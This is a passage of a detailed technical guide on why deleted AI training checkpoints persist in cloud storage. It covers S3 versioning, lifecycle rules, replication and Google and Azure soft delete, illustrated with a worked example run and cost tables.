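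With no lifecycle rule at all, the listing shows 70 TB and the other 4,970 TB stay in the bucket until somebody removes them. Enterprise Storage Forum's *AWS S3 Pricing* gives three price bands for S3 Standard, the default storage class, in US East. Toor, an executive at the storage vendor Cloudian, lists the same rates for 2026. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page defines a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which makes the 5,040 TB about 4.69 million billable gigabytes:

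| Price band | Billable GB | Rate per GB | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 TB | 51,200 | $0.023 | $1,200 |
| Next 450 TB | 460,800 | $0.022 | $10,100 |
| Everything above 500 TB | 4,181,866 | $0.021 | $87,800 |
| Total | 4,693,866 | | $99,100 |

The five visible checkpoints would cost about $1,500 a month on their own. The 355 hidden ones add about $97,600 a month, or $1.17 million a year. These are list prices, and a company that stores petabytes may have negotiated a discount.

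### Retaining newer versions can retain every checkpoint

`NoncurrentVersionExpiration` has an optional setting, `NewerNoncurrentVersions`, which appears in the console as "Number of newer versions to retain" and accepts values from 1 to 100. If every checkpoint has its own step-numbered keys, any value stops S3 from ever deleting a checkpoint, even though the setting looks like a sensible safety margin.

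The setting counts versions under a single key. Under `run7/step-12000/shard-0417`, the job wrote one version, A1, and the script then added a delete marker. The marker is the current version and A1 is the only noncurrent one. S3 deletes A1 only if it is old enough and the key has enough newer noncurrent versions. The key has none, because later steps are saved under other keys, so the rule won't delete A1 however old it gets.

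AWS's pages give slightly different thresholds for expiring a noncurrent version. In the list of lifecycle elements, the value is the number of newer noncurrent versions that must exist before S3 can expire a version, so a setting of 2 keeps two noncurrent versions. In the configuration examples, more than that number must exist, so the same setting keeps three. AWS's reference page for the action, *NoncurrentVersionExpiration*, supports the first reading by describing the value as the number of noncurrent versions S3 will retain. The difference doesn't matter for A1, which has no newer noncurrent versions and so doesn't meet the threshold even with a setting of 1.

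AWS contradicts itself in describing one of its own example lifecycle rules. The rule expires current versions after 60 days and noncurrent versions 30 days later, while retaining 10 newer noncurrent versions. AWS says that with this rule "all object versions are permanently removed 90 days after object creation", then adds in the same paragraph that more than 10 newer noncurrent versions must exist first. These statements conflict for a file that a job wrote only once. An engineer who copied the rule to a bucket of such checkpoints could reasonably expect them to be gone after 90 days, but S3 would keep them all.

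The setting works well for keys that a job overwrites. AWS's *Reduce storage costs with fewer noncurrent versions using Amazon S3 Lifecycle* recommends deleting noncurrent versions after one day but retaining the newest two, and shows a file with one current and two noncurrent versions after the rule has run. The table applies this advice to the two ways of naming checkpoints, once the run is over and S3 has finished deleting:

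| Lifecycle rule | Step-numbered keys, script keeps five | Fixed keys, each save overwrites the last |
|---|---|---|
| No noncurrent rule | 360 checkpoints, 5,040 TB | 360 checkpoints, 5,040 TB |
| One day, retain two newer versions | 360 checkpoints, 5,040 TB | 3 checkpoints, 42 TB |
| One day, retain none | 5 checkpoints, 70 TB | 1 checkpoint, 14 TB |

Retention also causes a problem for fixed keys when the team wants to remove the model entirely. If someone sends simple deletes for every file under `run7/latest/`, the finished checkpoint becomes the newest noncurrent version. A rule that retains the two newest noncurrent versions then keeps that checkpoint and the one before it indefinitely.

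If the script retries a simple delete, the second request adds another marker and makes the first one noncurrent. AWS treats noncurrent markers as noncurrent versions in other examples, so with a setting of 1, the first marker might count as the newer version required before S3 can purge A1. S3 would then purge only the few shards that the script deleted twice, and an engineer who checked one of those would wrongly conclude that the rule worked.

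To retain no old versions, the engineer should leave the field blank in the console or omit `NewerNoncurrentVersions` from the file, because S3 doesn't accept zero.

### Prefixes that match nothing

S3 accepts a rule whose filter matches no files. AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot Amazon S3 Lifecycle configuration rule issues* describes several ways to write one by accident. Applied to the example run, they look like this:

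| Prefix in the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `run7/` | Matches every file in the run |
| `Run7/` | Matches nothing, because prefixes are case-sensitive |
| `/run7/` | Matches nothing, because the keys don't begin with a slash |
| `run7/*` | Matches nothing, because S3 doesn't treat the asterisk as a wildcard |
| `run7` | Matches the run, but also `run70/`, `run71/` and so on |

Only the last row can destroy data the team meant to keep. The others leave 4,970 TB in place without an error message. A correct prefix can also become too narrow when the team starts a new run, because a rule for `run7/` doesn't cover `run8/` and each rule takes only one prefix. A bucket used only for checkpoints avoids this, because an empty filter covers everything in it, including future runs.

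A filter can also select by size. AWS publishes an example rule that deletes noncurrent objects smaller than one byte, which can clear out old delete markers. If an engineer copies this rule for the example run, S3 will delete nothing, because the size filter excludes every shard and each delete marker is the current version of its key.

When a program requests information about a current version that is due to expire, S3 returns the expiration date and the name of the rule. It doesn't return this information for noncurrent versions or delete markers, according to AWS re:Post's *Why isn't the lifecycle rule on my Amazon S3 bucket working*, so a rule for old versions is harder to check. One way to test such a rule is to upload a small file under its prefix, delete the file and look at the version listing several days later. If the old version is still there, the rule probably isn't working.

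### Tags that are missing or removed

Tags are labels that a program attaches to objects, such as `purge=yes`. Teams use them because S3 can't exclude a prefix from a rule. If a team wants to purge `run7/` but keep old versions under `run7/release/`, it can tag the files it wants to delete and filter the rule on that tag.

S3 then skips every file without the tag. Tags must match exactly in name and value, and a filter with several tags selects only files that have all of them. Suppose the training job tags its files but restarts at the end of day 20 with a configuration that doesn't. It writes another 120 checkpoints over the last third of the run, and the script hides 115 of them. Because those 115 checkpoints are untagged, they stay in the bucket indefinitely and take up 1,610 TB.

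Each version has its own tags, so a script that marks files for purging should add the tag before it deletes the file. After the deletion, the current version is a delete marker, and the script has to specify the old version's ID to tag its data.

Removing a tag can also save a version at the last moment. S3 checks tags daily to decide which files qualify for deletion, then checks again at deletion time and skips any file whose tag is gone. AWS suggests removing the tag to stop an unwanted deletion quickly, since changes to a rule can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Anyone who can edit the tags on old versions can therefore quietly keep a checkpoint that a team has to delete.

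Rules that remove leftover delete markers or unfinished uploads can't use tag filters, so a team that relies on tags needs a separate rule for those two actions. Filtering by prefix is safer for checkpoints if the team can arrange its keys so that everything under the prefix should be deleted.

### Archiving instead of deleting

Lifecycle rules can also move old versions to cheaper storage, with an action called `NoncurrentVersionTransition`. This cuts the bill but keeps the weights. Priyanka (2026), in *S3 cost calculator*, gives US East rates checked that September for AWS's two cheapest archive classes. At those rates, the 355 hidden checkpoints would cost:

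| Storage class | Rate per GB | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Standard | $0.021 to $0.023 | $97,600 |
| Glacier Flexible Retrieval | $0.0036 | $16,700 |
| Glacier Deep Archive | $0.00099 | $4,600 |

Moving the old checkpoints to Deep Archive would cut their storage bill by about 95 percent and leave all 4,970 TB recoverable. The transfer would cost under $20, because AWS charges by the number of files and checkpoint files are large. A manager who sees the bill fall that far could easily think the data had been deleted.

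Copying AWS's main example for versioned buckets can lead to this mistake. The example archives noncurrent versions after 30 days and deletes them after 365, but it also keeps the five newest noncurrent versions of each object. Step-numbered keys make each checkpoint a separate object, so S3 would archive every hidden checkpoint and never delete any.

Archive classes also have minimum charges, which can discourage a team from deleting later. AWS bills for at least 90 days of storage in Flexible Retrieval and at least 180 in Deep Archive. If the team moved its checkpoints to Deep Archive and purged them the next day, it would still owe for about six months of storage, or roughly $27,500. The charge doesn't delay the deletion. Deleting directly from S3 Standard incurs no such charge, and if a version qualifies for both deletion and archiving on the same day, S3 deletes it.

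### How long a one-day rule takes

S3 counts a noncurrent version's days from when a newer version replaces it or a delete marker hides it, regardless of the file's own age. In *Mastering AWS lifecycle configuration*, the backup company Rewind describes misunderstanding this. It expected S3 to remove a version from January 31, 2022 because the file was more than 365 days old, but that version had stayed current until the following September, so its 365 days started then.

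S3 next adds the number of days in the rule and rounds the result up to the following midnight UTC. In an AWS re:Post example, a version becomes noncurrent at 11:30 on January 2. A one-day rule brings the time to 11:30 on January 3, which S3 rounds up to 00:00 on January 4, 36.5 hours after the version became noncurrent. A one-day rule can therefore mean a wait of 24 to 48 hours, depending on the time of day when the script hides the file.

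The script in the example run hides 12 checkpoints a day. Those it hides on Monday each become a day old at some point on Tuesday, and all 12 qualify for deletion at midnight at the start of Wednesday. Just before that midnight, the bucket holds Monday's 12 and Tuesday's 12. Just after it, only Tuesday's should remain. Longer settings follow the same pattern:

| `NoncurrentDays` | Hidden checkpoints still stored during the run | Data |
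|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 24 | 168 to 336 TB |
| 7 | 84 to 96 | 1,176 to 1,344 TB |
| 30 | All of them, up to 355 | Up to 4,970 TB |

The first two rows describe the bucket after the rule has started deleting. The 30-day rule deletes nothing until after the run ends. Even with a one-day rule, the hidden checkpoints that remain are always the newest, and on the last day of training they are nearly as good as the finished model. A team that can't accept this has to delete the versions itself, and AWS doesn't charge for the delete requests.

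The delay gives engineers some time to undo a mistake. For buckets with lifecycle rules, AWS recommends copying the old version back under the same key instead of deleting the newer versions or delete markers that hide it. S3 can take a while to register that deletion, and in the meantime the rule might destroy the version they want to restore.

All these figures are minimums, because a version becomes eligible for deletion at midnight, but S3 queues it and removes it later. AWS warns of a delay without giving a maximum. STACKIT, another provider with S3-style storage, says in its *S3 Lifecycle Configuration* that removal takes up to about 10 days. In the example run, each day of delay would leave another 12 checkpoints, or 168 TB, in the bucket, so a 10-day delay would add 1,680 TB.

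AWS stops charging for a version when it qualifies for deletion, even if S3 hasn't removed it yet, so the bill can fall while the weights are still there. Versions awaiting deletion may still appear in listings, and a team should assume that people can read them until they disappear from the version listing. AWS advises checking those listings before changing or disabling a rule. If an engineer adds a rule to purge 355 checkpoints and removes the rule the next morning, some of the checkpoints may remain.

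S3 doesn't queue old versions for deletion if Object Lock protects them or their replication is pending or has failed, even if they match a correctly written lifecycle rule.

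## How replicas outlive the original

Companies replicate important buckets so that they still have the data if a region fails or an intruder wipes the first copy. When a bucket holds checkpoints, replication puts complete copies of the weights in a second bucket. S3 replicates few of the later deletions from the first bucket, so the replicas can remain long after the originals are gone.

### How S3 copies a new object

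To start replication, an engineer attaches a rule to the source bucket. S3 then copies each new object that matches the rule into a destination bucket. According to AWS's *Replicating objects within and across Regions*, a source can have several destinations, which can be in the same region or another one and can belong to a different AWS account. S3 makes the copy in the background after the upload finishes, so the training job doesn't wait for it.

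This configuration replicates the example run:

```
{
  "Role": "ROLE-ARN",
  "Rules": [
    {
      "ID": "copy-checkpoints",
      "Priority": 1,
      "Status": "Enabled",
      "Filter": { "Prefix": "run7/" },
      "DeleteMarkerReplication": { "Status": "Disabled" },
      "Destination": { "Bucket": "arn:aws:s3:::SECOND-BUCKET" }
    }
  ]
}
```

`Role` gives S3 permission to read from one bucket and write to the other. `DeleteMarkerReplication` controls whether S3 also copies delete markers.

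A replica keeps the original's metadata, creation time and version ID. When the job writes version A1 of `run7/step-12000/shard-0417`, the second bucket also gets a 14 GB copy with the ID A1. If a program logged that ID during the upload, anyone with the log and the right permissions can use the ID to request that version from either bucket.

The replication rule covers only objects written after it takes effect. To copy older ones, an engineer has to run a separate S3 Batch Replication job. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* lists further limits. S3 doesn't copy bucket settings, so a lifecycle rule on the source doesn't apply in the destination. It also doesn't automatically copy replicas onward, so if a second rule copies objects from bucket B to bucket C, the replicas that B received from bucket A aren't copied to C.

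Changing a replication rule's destination can leave replicas in a bucket that the team forgets. Suppose the team in the example switches its rule to a new bucket at the end of day 15. The old bucket keeps the first 180 checkpoints, or 2,520 TB, and the new one receives only the rest, because S3 doesn't resend files it has already copied. The replication configuration now lists only the new bucket, so an engineer who relies on it to find replicas will miss half of them.

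Replicas can also be harder to delete than the originals. If the source has no Object Lock retention period but the destination has a default one, S3 applies the destination's period to every replica. The team could then destroy a checkpoint in the source bucket right away but have to wait months to destroy its replica.

A rule can also place replicas directly in an archive class. Storing all 360 checkpoints in Deep Archive would cost only about $4,600 a month, a charge that a large AI company could easily overlook.

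### What reaches the destination after a deletion

S3 handles simple deletes differently depending on which of two formats a replication rule uses. A rule in the newer format, like the one above, contains a `Filter` element, while a rule in the older format has no `Filter` and puts any `Prefix` directly in the rule. The table shows what S3 sends to the destination in each case.

| Event in the source bucket | Older format | Newer format, default | Newer format, marker replication on |
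|---|---|---|---|
| A simple delete adds a marker | The marker | Nothing | The marker |
| A version delete destroys a version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A lifecycle rule hides a current version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A lifecycle rule destroys a noncurrent version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

No setting makes S3 replicate the deletion of a specific object version. AWS explains that this "protects data from malicious deletions". If S3 did replicate these deletions, an intruder with stolen credentials could destroy every version in the source bucket and the backup with it. The reasoning is sound, especially when the destination bucket belongs to a separate account with separate administrators. But the replicas also remain when the team itself deletes the weights from the source bucket.

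S3 doesn't replicate version deletes, and removing a delete marker is a version delete. If delete marker replication is on and someone restores a file in the source bucket by removing its marker, the copied marker stays in the destination bucket and keeps the replica hidden there.

A bucket's age can affect which format it uses. Documentation that AWS published in January 2017 describes S3 copying delete markers as normal behavior. The newer format at first couldn't copy them at all, and AWS's *Managing delete marker replication in Amazon S3* recommended the older one, together with lifecycle rules on both buckets, to customers who had to comply with privacy laws such as the GDPR. AWS added marker replication to the newer format in November 2020. This command shows which format a bucket uses and whether the option is on:

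```
aws s3api get-bucket-replication --bucket BUCKET
```

Delete marker replication doesn't work with rules that select files by tag, according to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*. It also requires a separate permission, `s3:ReplicateDelete`. Without it, the replication role can still copy new checkpoints to the destination, but not delete markers.

### The example run in two buckets

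Suppose the team replicates the example run from the first day, and the source bucket has the one-day lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions. The cleanup script sends its usual simple deletes. Some days after the run, the source holds five checkpoints and nothing else. What the destination holds depends on its own settings:

| Marker replication | Lifecycle rule in the destination | Visible there | Stored there |
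|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 360 checkpoints | 5,040 TB |
| Off | Same one-day rule | 360 checkpoints | 5,040 TB |
| On | None | 5 checkpoints | 5,040 TB |
| On | Same one-day rule | 5 checkpoints | 70 TB |

With the default settings, the destination bucket holds all 360 checkpoints as current files. Anyone who can list and read current files there can download them, even without permission to read old versions. Denying `s3:GetObjectVersion` in both buckets would therefore not protect the copies in the destination.

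AWS advises customers who want the same lifecycle configuration on both buckets to enable it on both. That alone isn't enough for this run, because the rule deletes noncurrent versions and the destination has none without delete markers. A rule that expires current versions by age would eventually expire the five newest checkpoints too.

If delete marker replication is on, the destination bucket keeps 355 checkpoints as noncurrent versions until a lifecycle rule in that bucket removes them or somebody deletes them by version ID. AWS's *Manage costs for replicated delete markers in a disaster recovery setup* recommends pairing delete marker replication with lifecycle rules in both buckets. Turning it on after the script has run probably won't hide the checkpoints in the destination, because live replication covers only new writes and the script has already added its markers.

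When a job overwrites fixed keys such as `run7/latest/shard-0417`, each overwrite reaches the destination as a new version and makes the previous one noncurrent there too. Copying the lifecycle rule to the second bucket is then enough, even with marker replication off.

### How long replication takes

Replication lag affects both saves and deletes. After a save, the second bucket doesn't have the new checkpoint until S3 finishes copying it. After a delete with marker replication on, the second bucket still shows the old checkpoint until the delete marker arrives. A late marker also delays the start of the one-day rule in that bucket.

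AWS makes no time commitment for ordinary replication. Its *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects* says most objects arrive within 15 minutes, but replication can take up to 48 hours. Large objects can take several hours.

Customers can pay for S3 Replication Time Control. According to AWS (2024), it is designed to replicate 99.99 percent of objects within 15 minutes, but the contract commits AWS to 99.9 percent in a billing month. In the example run, 360 of the 360,000 files could arrive late without breaching that commitment. If AWS misses it, the customer's only remedy under the *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement* is a credit against the charges, starting at 10 percent.

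The commitment excludes delete markers, so AWS doesn't promise how soon a deleted checkpoint will disappear from view in the second bucket. It also doesn't apply while replication traffic exceeds a default quota of 1 gigabit per second, according to AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control*. The example run writes 14 TB every two hours, an average of 15.6 gigabits per second, so the commitment wouldn't cover its checkpoints either unless the team has asked AWS for a higher quota.

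Published measurements show much shorter delays, but mostly for much smaller files. In *Serverless Replication of Object Storage across Multi-Vendor Clouds and Regions*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed S3 with Replication Time Control from Virginia to Canada, Ireland and Japan. They also timed Microsoft Azure's replication from its US East region to three others.

| Service | File size | Delay |
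|---|---|---|
| S3 with time control | 1 MB | 21 to 25 seconds |
| S3 with time control | 128 MB | 15 to 17 seconds |
| S3 with time control | 1 GB | 25 to 27 seconds |
| Azure object replication | 1 MB to 1 GB | 61 to 75 seconds |

Shu and colleagues also replayed an hour of real storage traffic, with about 990,000 uploads and deletes, between two US regions. S3 typically took about 20 seconds from a finished upload to a successful read in the other region, and during bursts the slowest 0.01 percent took more than 30 seconds. They were promoting a faster system of their own, so they had no reason to understate S3's delays. Because they timed only uploads, their figures don't show how long delete markers take to replicate.

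Replication times varied more in a production system. *A Chunked-Object Pattern for Multi-Region Large Payload Storage in Managed NoSQL Databases* (Chinthareddy, 2025) analyzed six months of data from a financial service that kept records in a replicated database and their 1 MB payloads in S3. The payloads reached the second region an average of 4.2 seconds after the records, and 1 percent took 28.5 seconds or more. At peak load, transactions with several files took over three minutes. Chinthareddy states that no major cloud provider commits to a replication time, which overlooks the S3 feature that does. He also doesn't say whether the system used that feature.

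Larger files can time out on slower links. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) tested MinIO, storage software that companies can run on their own servers and that accepts S3 requests. Of 567 transfers from 63 sites to one data center, 11 timed out, all of them among the 189 transfers of 512 MiB files, the largest size tested. A shard in the example run is 26 times that size. Shu and colleagues tested S3 with time control on files of up to 100 GB, and their chart shows copies taking a few minutes at most. But that test ran between two US regions and didn't involve 1,000 large files arriving together. For checkpoints, AWS's "several hours" is a safer planning assumption than 20 seconds.

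### Deleting a version before its copy arrives

If an engineer purges a checkpoint soon after the job saves it, the version deletes may reach S3 while it is still copying the files. Those deletes can stop the copy. AWS's *Receiving replication failure events with Amazon S3 Event Notifications* lists a failure code, `SrcVersionNotFound`, for cases where S3 can't find the source version, and explains that somebody may have deleted it before replication finished. AWS doesn't say whether deletion always stops the copy, or whether a copy that has already started can still finish.

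The engineer can't check this in the source bucket afterwards, because the status label was deleted with the version. It is safer to wait until S3 has finished copying, or to check the destination for the version ID over the next few days. A simple delete doesn't raise the same question, because it leaves the version in place for S3 to copy.

### Replication status

S3 labels every object that a replication rule covers. AWS's *Getting replication status information* gives four values:

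| Status | Where it appears | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `PENDING` | Source | S3 hasn't finished copying the object to every destination |
| `COMPLETED` | Source | S3 has copied the object to every destination |
| `FAILED` | Source | At least one destination didn't receive everything |
| `REPLICA` | Destination | S3 created this object by replication |

If a bucket or region is temporarily unavailable, the status stays `PENDING` and S3 resumes copying later. If permissions are missing, the status becomes `FAILED` and S3 doesn't retry those objects.

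A replica can exist even when the replication status is `FAILED`. If S3 copies an object to one of two destinations but not the other, it marks the object as failed. AWS's *Detect stalled Amazon S3 live replication to prevent unexpected storage costs* adds that the status is also `FAILED` when the data arrives but its tags or Object Lock settings fail to copy. A team that has to destroy the weights therefore still needs to check every destination.

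To see the status of a hidden file, an engineer has to include its version ID:

```
aws s3api head-object --bucket BUCKET \
  --key run7/step-12000/shard-0417 --version-id A1
```

### How a broken permission keeps old checkpoints

Lifecycle rules have long left objects alone while their replication is pending, so that S3 doesn't delete the original before the copy exists, but they used to act on objects whose replication had failed. An older edition of AWS's *Getting replication status information* says that lifecycle actions wait only until the status becomes `COMPLETED` or `FAILED`, so a lifecycle rule could delete the only copy of a file after replication failed.

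AWS closed that gap in April 2026, when *Amazon S3 Lifecycle pauses actions on objects that are unable to replicate* (2026) announced that lifecycle rules no longer expire or archive objects whose replication has failed. The change applied automatically to existing rules in 37 regions. It is a sensible default for backups, but weights that fail to replicate can now remain indefinitely despite a one-day deletion rule, even if no one has edited the rule.

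Suppose the example run replicates normally for ten days. Then an administrator tightens the policy on the destination's encryption key, and the replication role can no longer use it. Uploads to the source bucket still succeed, so the training job runs without errors, but S3 marks each new checkpoint's replication status as `FAILED`. The cleanup script keeps hiding old checkpoints, and an ordinary listing of the source looks normal.

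By the end of the run, the job has written 240 checkpoints since the change. The newest five are visible. The other 235, which total 3,290 TB, are hidden behind delete markers. Their replication status is failed, so the lifecycle rule skips them. Before April 2026, S3 would have started deleting them within a day or two after the script hid them. If marker replication is off, the destination still holds the 120 checkpoints from the first ten days as current files. All 360 checkpoints still exist across the two buckets.

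Correcting the key policy fixes replication only for new files. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* gives two ways to deal with versions that have already failed to replicate. One is to run Batch Replication, after which the lifecycle rule resumes. This suits a team that wants a backup, but here it would copy 235 unwanted checkpoints into the second bucket before removing them from the first. Deleting the failed versions directly is the right choice for getting rid of the weights.

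A team can also cause this problem by deleting the destination bucket to get rid of the replicas but leaving the replication rule on the source. S3 then has nowhere to copy new checkpoints, so it marks their replication as failed, and the lifecycle rule doesn't purge them. Removing or disabling the replication rule before deleting the bucket avoids this.

AWS keeps charging for objects that failed to replicate after their expiry date. At list prices, the 235 hidden checkpoints would add about $65,000 a month, so the team could notice the problem from its bill. AWS notes that teams often discover stalled replication weeks or months later, during a billing review or a recovery test. S3 can report failures within minutes, but only with replication metrics turned on. These cost about $1.20 a month per rule and are off by default unless the team pays for Replication Time Control.

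### Which services replicate deletions

Other services differ in which deletions they replicate, though Tencent Cloud's object store follows S3 closely. According to Tencent Cloud's *Actions*, customers can choose to replicate delete markers, but the service never replicates version deletes or lifecycle deletions. Tencent also cites malicious deletion as the reason.

MinIO can replicate both kinds of delete. An administrator has to turn on each kind with the options `delete` and `delete-marker`, according to *Object Deletion*, a copy of the MinIO documentation hosted by Pigsty, another software project.

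| Service | Delete markers from simple deletes | Version deletes | Lifecycle deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, newer format | Optional | Never | Never |
| Tencent Cloud | Optional | Never | Never |
| MinIO bucket replication | Optional | Optional | Never |

When MinIO replicates a version delete, it removes the remote copy before the source version. Until the remote deletion succeeds, the source version can still appear in listings with a pending status, so someone purging weights can see from the source bucket that the deletion is unfinished. S3 removes the version from the source immediately, even if a replica remains elsewhere.

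MinIO also offers site replication, which keeps whole clusters in sync and replicates all delete operations. An intruder who can delete versions at one site can therefore destroy the copies at the others, a risk AWS designed S3 to avoid. That risk may be acceptable for intermediate checkpoints that a team plans to discard within hours. For the finished model, a backup that survives a malicious delete is probably worth the extra work of purging it separately.

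Even a system designed to replicate deletions can miss one. Ceph, an open-source storage system that accepts S3 requests, can keep two sites synchronized. Ceph's *Bug #58939* describes a case in which the secondary site copied an object, the primary then deleted it, and an error stopped the synchronization before the deletion reached the secondary. When the process restarted, it began reading the change log past the entry for the deletion, so the secondary never processed that entry and kept the object.

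In Red Hat's bug tracker, shilpa (2025) reported a later Ceph fault in which deleting an object destroyed its data at the primary site but left the copy at the secondary site underneath a delete marker. According to the report, this happened every time, so it didn't depend on an interruption. The report lists a fixed version of the software and was closed in January 2026.

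## How other storage services and training tools retain deleted weights

S3 keeps old versions only if somebody has enabled versioning. Google Cloud Storage also offers versioning, but it has a separate setting called soft delete that keeps deleted files restorable for a fixed period. Soft delete is on by default, so a team that has never changed its storage settings may still be able to restore checkpoints deleted in the past week.

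### Soft delete on Google Cloud

When soft delete is on, Google keeps deleted and overwritten files for seven days by default. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the bucket's owner can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or set it to 0 to turn the feature off. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that the company enabled the feature on both new and existing buckets when it launched in March 2024, so older buckets probably have it too, unless somebody has turned it off. Rapid Bucket, a type of bucket confined to a single zone, doesn't support soft delete.

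Nobody can read a soft-deleted file without restoring it, and it appears in listings only if the request includes a flag. Restoring it requires permissions that Google Cloud includes in its Storage Admin role, and creates a live file that colleagues can see. Soft-deleted weights are therefore harder to steal unnoticed than old versions in S3, which a thief can read without changing anything in the bucket.

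Anyone with the right permissions can restore files in bulk, such as all those deleted between two given times. Google says bulk restores run at roughly 10 million files an hour. A week of deleted checkpoints from the example run is only 84,000 files, although files of 14 GB may take longer than that rate suggests.

Restoring a file makes a new copy and leaves the soft-deleted original in place. If somebody restores a checkpoint and then deletes it again, the bucket holds two soft-deleted copies, and the second stays for another full retention period.

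Soft delete also covers whole buckets. Even if an engineer deletes a bucket to get rid of a model, anyone with the right permissions can restore the bucket and its files for the next seven days. Google's web console can restore both together, while the command-line tool restores the empty bucket first and needs a second step for the files. A new bucket with the old name blocks the restore until somebody deletes the new bucket.

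### The example run with soft delete

The cleanup script in the example run deletes 12 checkpoints a day. With the default setting, Google holds the last seven days of them, which is 84 checkpoints or 1,176 TB. Longer periods hold everything the script deleted:

| Retention period | Deleted checkpoints held when the run ends | Data | When the last one goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 TB | Immediately |
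| 7 days | 84 | 1,176 TB | 7 days after the run |
| 30 days | 355 | 4,970 TB | 30 days after the run |
| 90 days | 355 | 4,970 TB | 90 days after the run |

The default is short, but as with a one-day lifecycle rule on S3, the deleted checkpoints that remain are always the newest.

Google charges the same rate for soft-deleted data as for live data. It calculates the cost by multiplying the retention period in months by the amount deleted and the monthly price. At the $0.02 per GB in Google's example, seven days of soft delete would add about $22,900 over the run. The five visible checkpoints cost about $1,400 a month. Google expects a "modest billing impact" for most customers, and the impact in its worked example is about 2 percent. The customer in that example deletes only a small part of what it stores, whereas a training job deletes nearly everything it writes.

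### Lifecycle rules and versioning on Google Cloud

Google's lifecycle rules can't remove soft-deleted files or move them to cheaper storage. When a rule deletes a live file, the file becomes soft-deleted. Nobody can shorten the retention period of a file that is already soft-deleted. Google presents this as protection against malicious deletion, much as AWS does with replicas, but the team that owns the weights also has to wait for the period to end before the weights are permanently deleted.

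If the bucket also has versioning, deleting the live file makes it a noncurrent version, which people can still read. Soft delete starts only when somebody or a lifecycle rule deletes that noncurrent version.

If the example bucket has versioning, a lifecycle rule that deletes noncurrent versions after one day, and the default soft delete, each checkpoint spends at least one day as a noncurrent version and then seven days soft-deleted. The bucket therefore holds at least 96 deleted checkpoints, or 1,344 TB. Without the lifecycle rule, the checkpoints are never soft-deleted, so the seven-day limit never applies and all 355 stay in the bucket as readable noncurrent versions.

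### Turning soft delete off

Turning soft delete off affects only later deletions. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* states that files already soft-deleted stay until their original retention period ends. If the team in the example turns it off at the end of day 20, the 84 checkpoints already held expire at a rate of 12 a day, with the last going on day 27. Shortening the retention period also affects only later deletions, so a checkpoint deleted under a 90-day policy stays for 90 days even if somebody cuts the policy to seven days the next morning.

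If an engineer deletes the final five checkpoints and then turns soft delete off, the finished model can still be restored for a week. Turning soft delete off first makes the deletions permanent, provided the change has taken effect. Google recommends waiting at least 30 seconds after that before starting a bulk delete, because parts of its system may still be using the old setting.

An organization can also change the default for new buckets by attaching a tag named `storage.defaultSoftDeletePolicy` with the value `0d`. This doesn't change existing buckets or prevent anyone from turning soft delete on for a particular bucket.

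### Marin's training buckets

Marin, an open project that trains AI models, tells users in its setup guide to disable soft delete as soon as they create a bucket. It explains that training jobs constantly write and remove multi-gigabyte checkpoints and compilation caches, so keeping each one for seven days "quickly explodes storage usage". Google also recommends keeping temporary files in buckets without soft delete. Marin's concern is cost rather than theft, but disabling soft delete also removes the seven-day period in which somebody could restore deleted weights.

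These commands, adapted from Marin's guide, turn soft delete off, check the setting and look for deleted buckets that are still restorable:

```
# Turn soft delete off
gcloud storage buckets update gs://BUCKET --clear-soft-delete

# Check the bucket's setting
gcloud storage buckets describe gs://BUCKET \
  --format="value(soft_delete_policy)"

# List soft-deleted buckets
gcloud storage ls --buckets --soft-deleted
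```

Marin asks users to repeat the check on each bucket every month and to look for soft-deleted buckets too. It keeps the settings for its shared buckets in a reviewed configuration file and applies them with Pulumi, a tool that manages cloud settings through code. Both precautions make sense because a bucket that somebody recreates by hand will have soft delete on again.

Marin reserves keys that begin with `tmp/ttl=Nd/` for intermediate checkpoints and other short-lived files. Lifecycle rules delete each file N days after a job writes it, where N can be 1 through 7, 14 or 30. A job's author chooses N when saving the file, and the rules delete the file even if the job crashes before its own cleanup runs.

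This works as intended only because soft delete is off. If it were on, files under `tmp/ttl=3d/` would stay restorable for about ten days. The rules also count from when a file is written, so they delete checkpoints whether or not the team still needs them. If the example run saved everything under `tmp/ttl=1d/`, the bucket would never hold much more than 12 checkpoints, or 168 TB, but the finished model would also be deleted within a day or so unless somebody copied it elsewhere.

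Marin warns that users can't recover deleted files once soft delete is off, and suggests lifecycle rules or replication for anyone who needs backups. Replication provides a second copy, which the team would have to purge separately, but lifecycle rules can't restore a file that a script deleted by mistake. Going without recovery is reasonable for checkpoints that a job replaces every two hours, but the finished model is better kept in a separate bucket with its own settings.

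### Soft delete and versioning on Azure

Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage calls a file a blob and a bucket a container, and groups containers into storage accounts. According to Microsoft's overview, blob soft delete applies to a whole account and keeps deleted blobs for 1 to 365 days. As on Google Cloud, nobody can read a soft-deleted blob without restoring it, and turning soft delete off doesn't release data already held.

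Microsoft's pages differ on whether blob soft delete is on by default. *Choosing between blob soft delete and blob versioning* describes both features as disabled by default. According to Microsoft's setup guide, blob soft delete is on in accounts created in the Azure web portal and off in accounts created with PowerShell or the Azure command-line tool. The same delete request can therefore have different results in two accounts at the same company. An engineer should check each account's setting instead of relying on either page.

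When a job overwrites a blob, Azure saves the earlier contents as a soft-deleted snapshot. If the example run saved every checkpoint under the same names, a seven-day retention setting would keep 84 earlier checkpoints, the same number as if the run had deleted them. Azure's resource logs don't record the creation of these snapshots, so the overwrites appear there as ordinary writes.

When versioning and soft delete are both on, deleting a blob turns its current version into a previous version, which Azure keeps until somebody or a lifecycle policy deletes it. The soft delete period begins only after that second deletion. In the example run, all 355 deleted checkpoints would therefore stay indefinitely, although an administrator who sees "7 days" in the soft delete settings could reasonably conclude that they last a week. Anyone with permission can read the checkpoints by version ID without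 restoring them. Microsoft recommends using both features for critical data, with a lifecycle policy for old versions to limit the cost.

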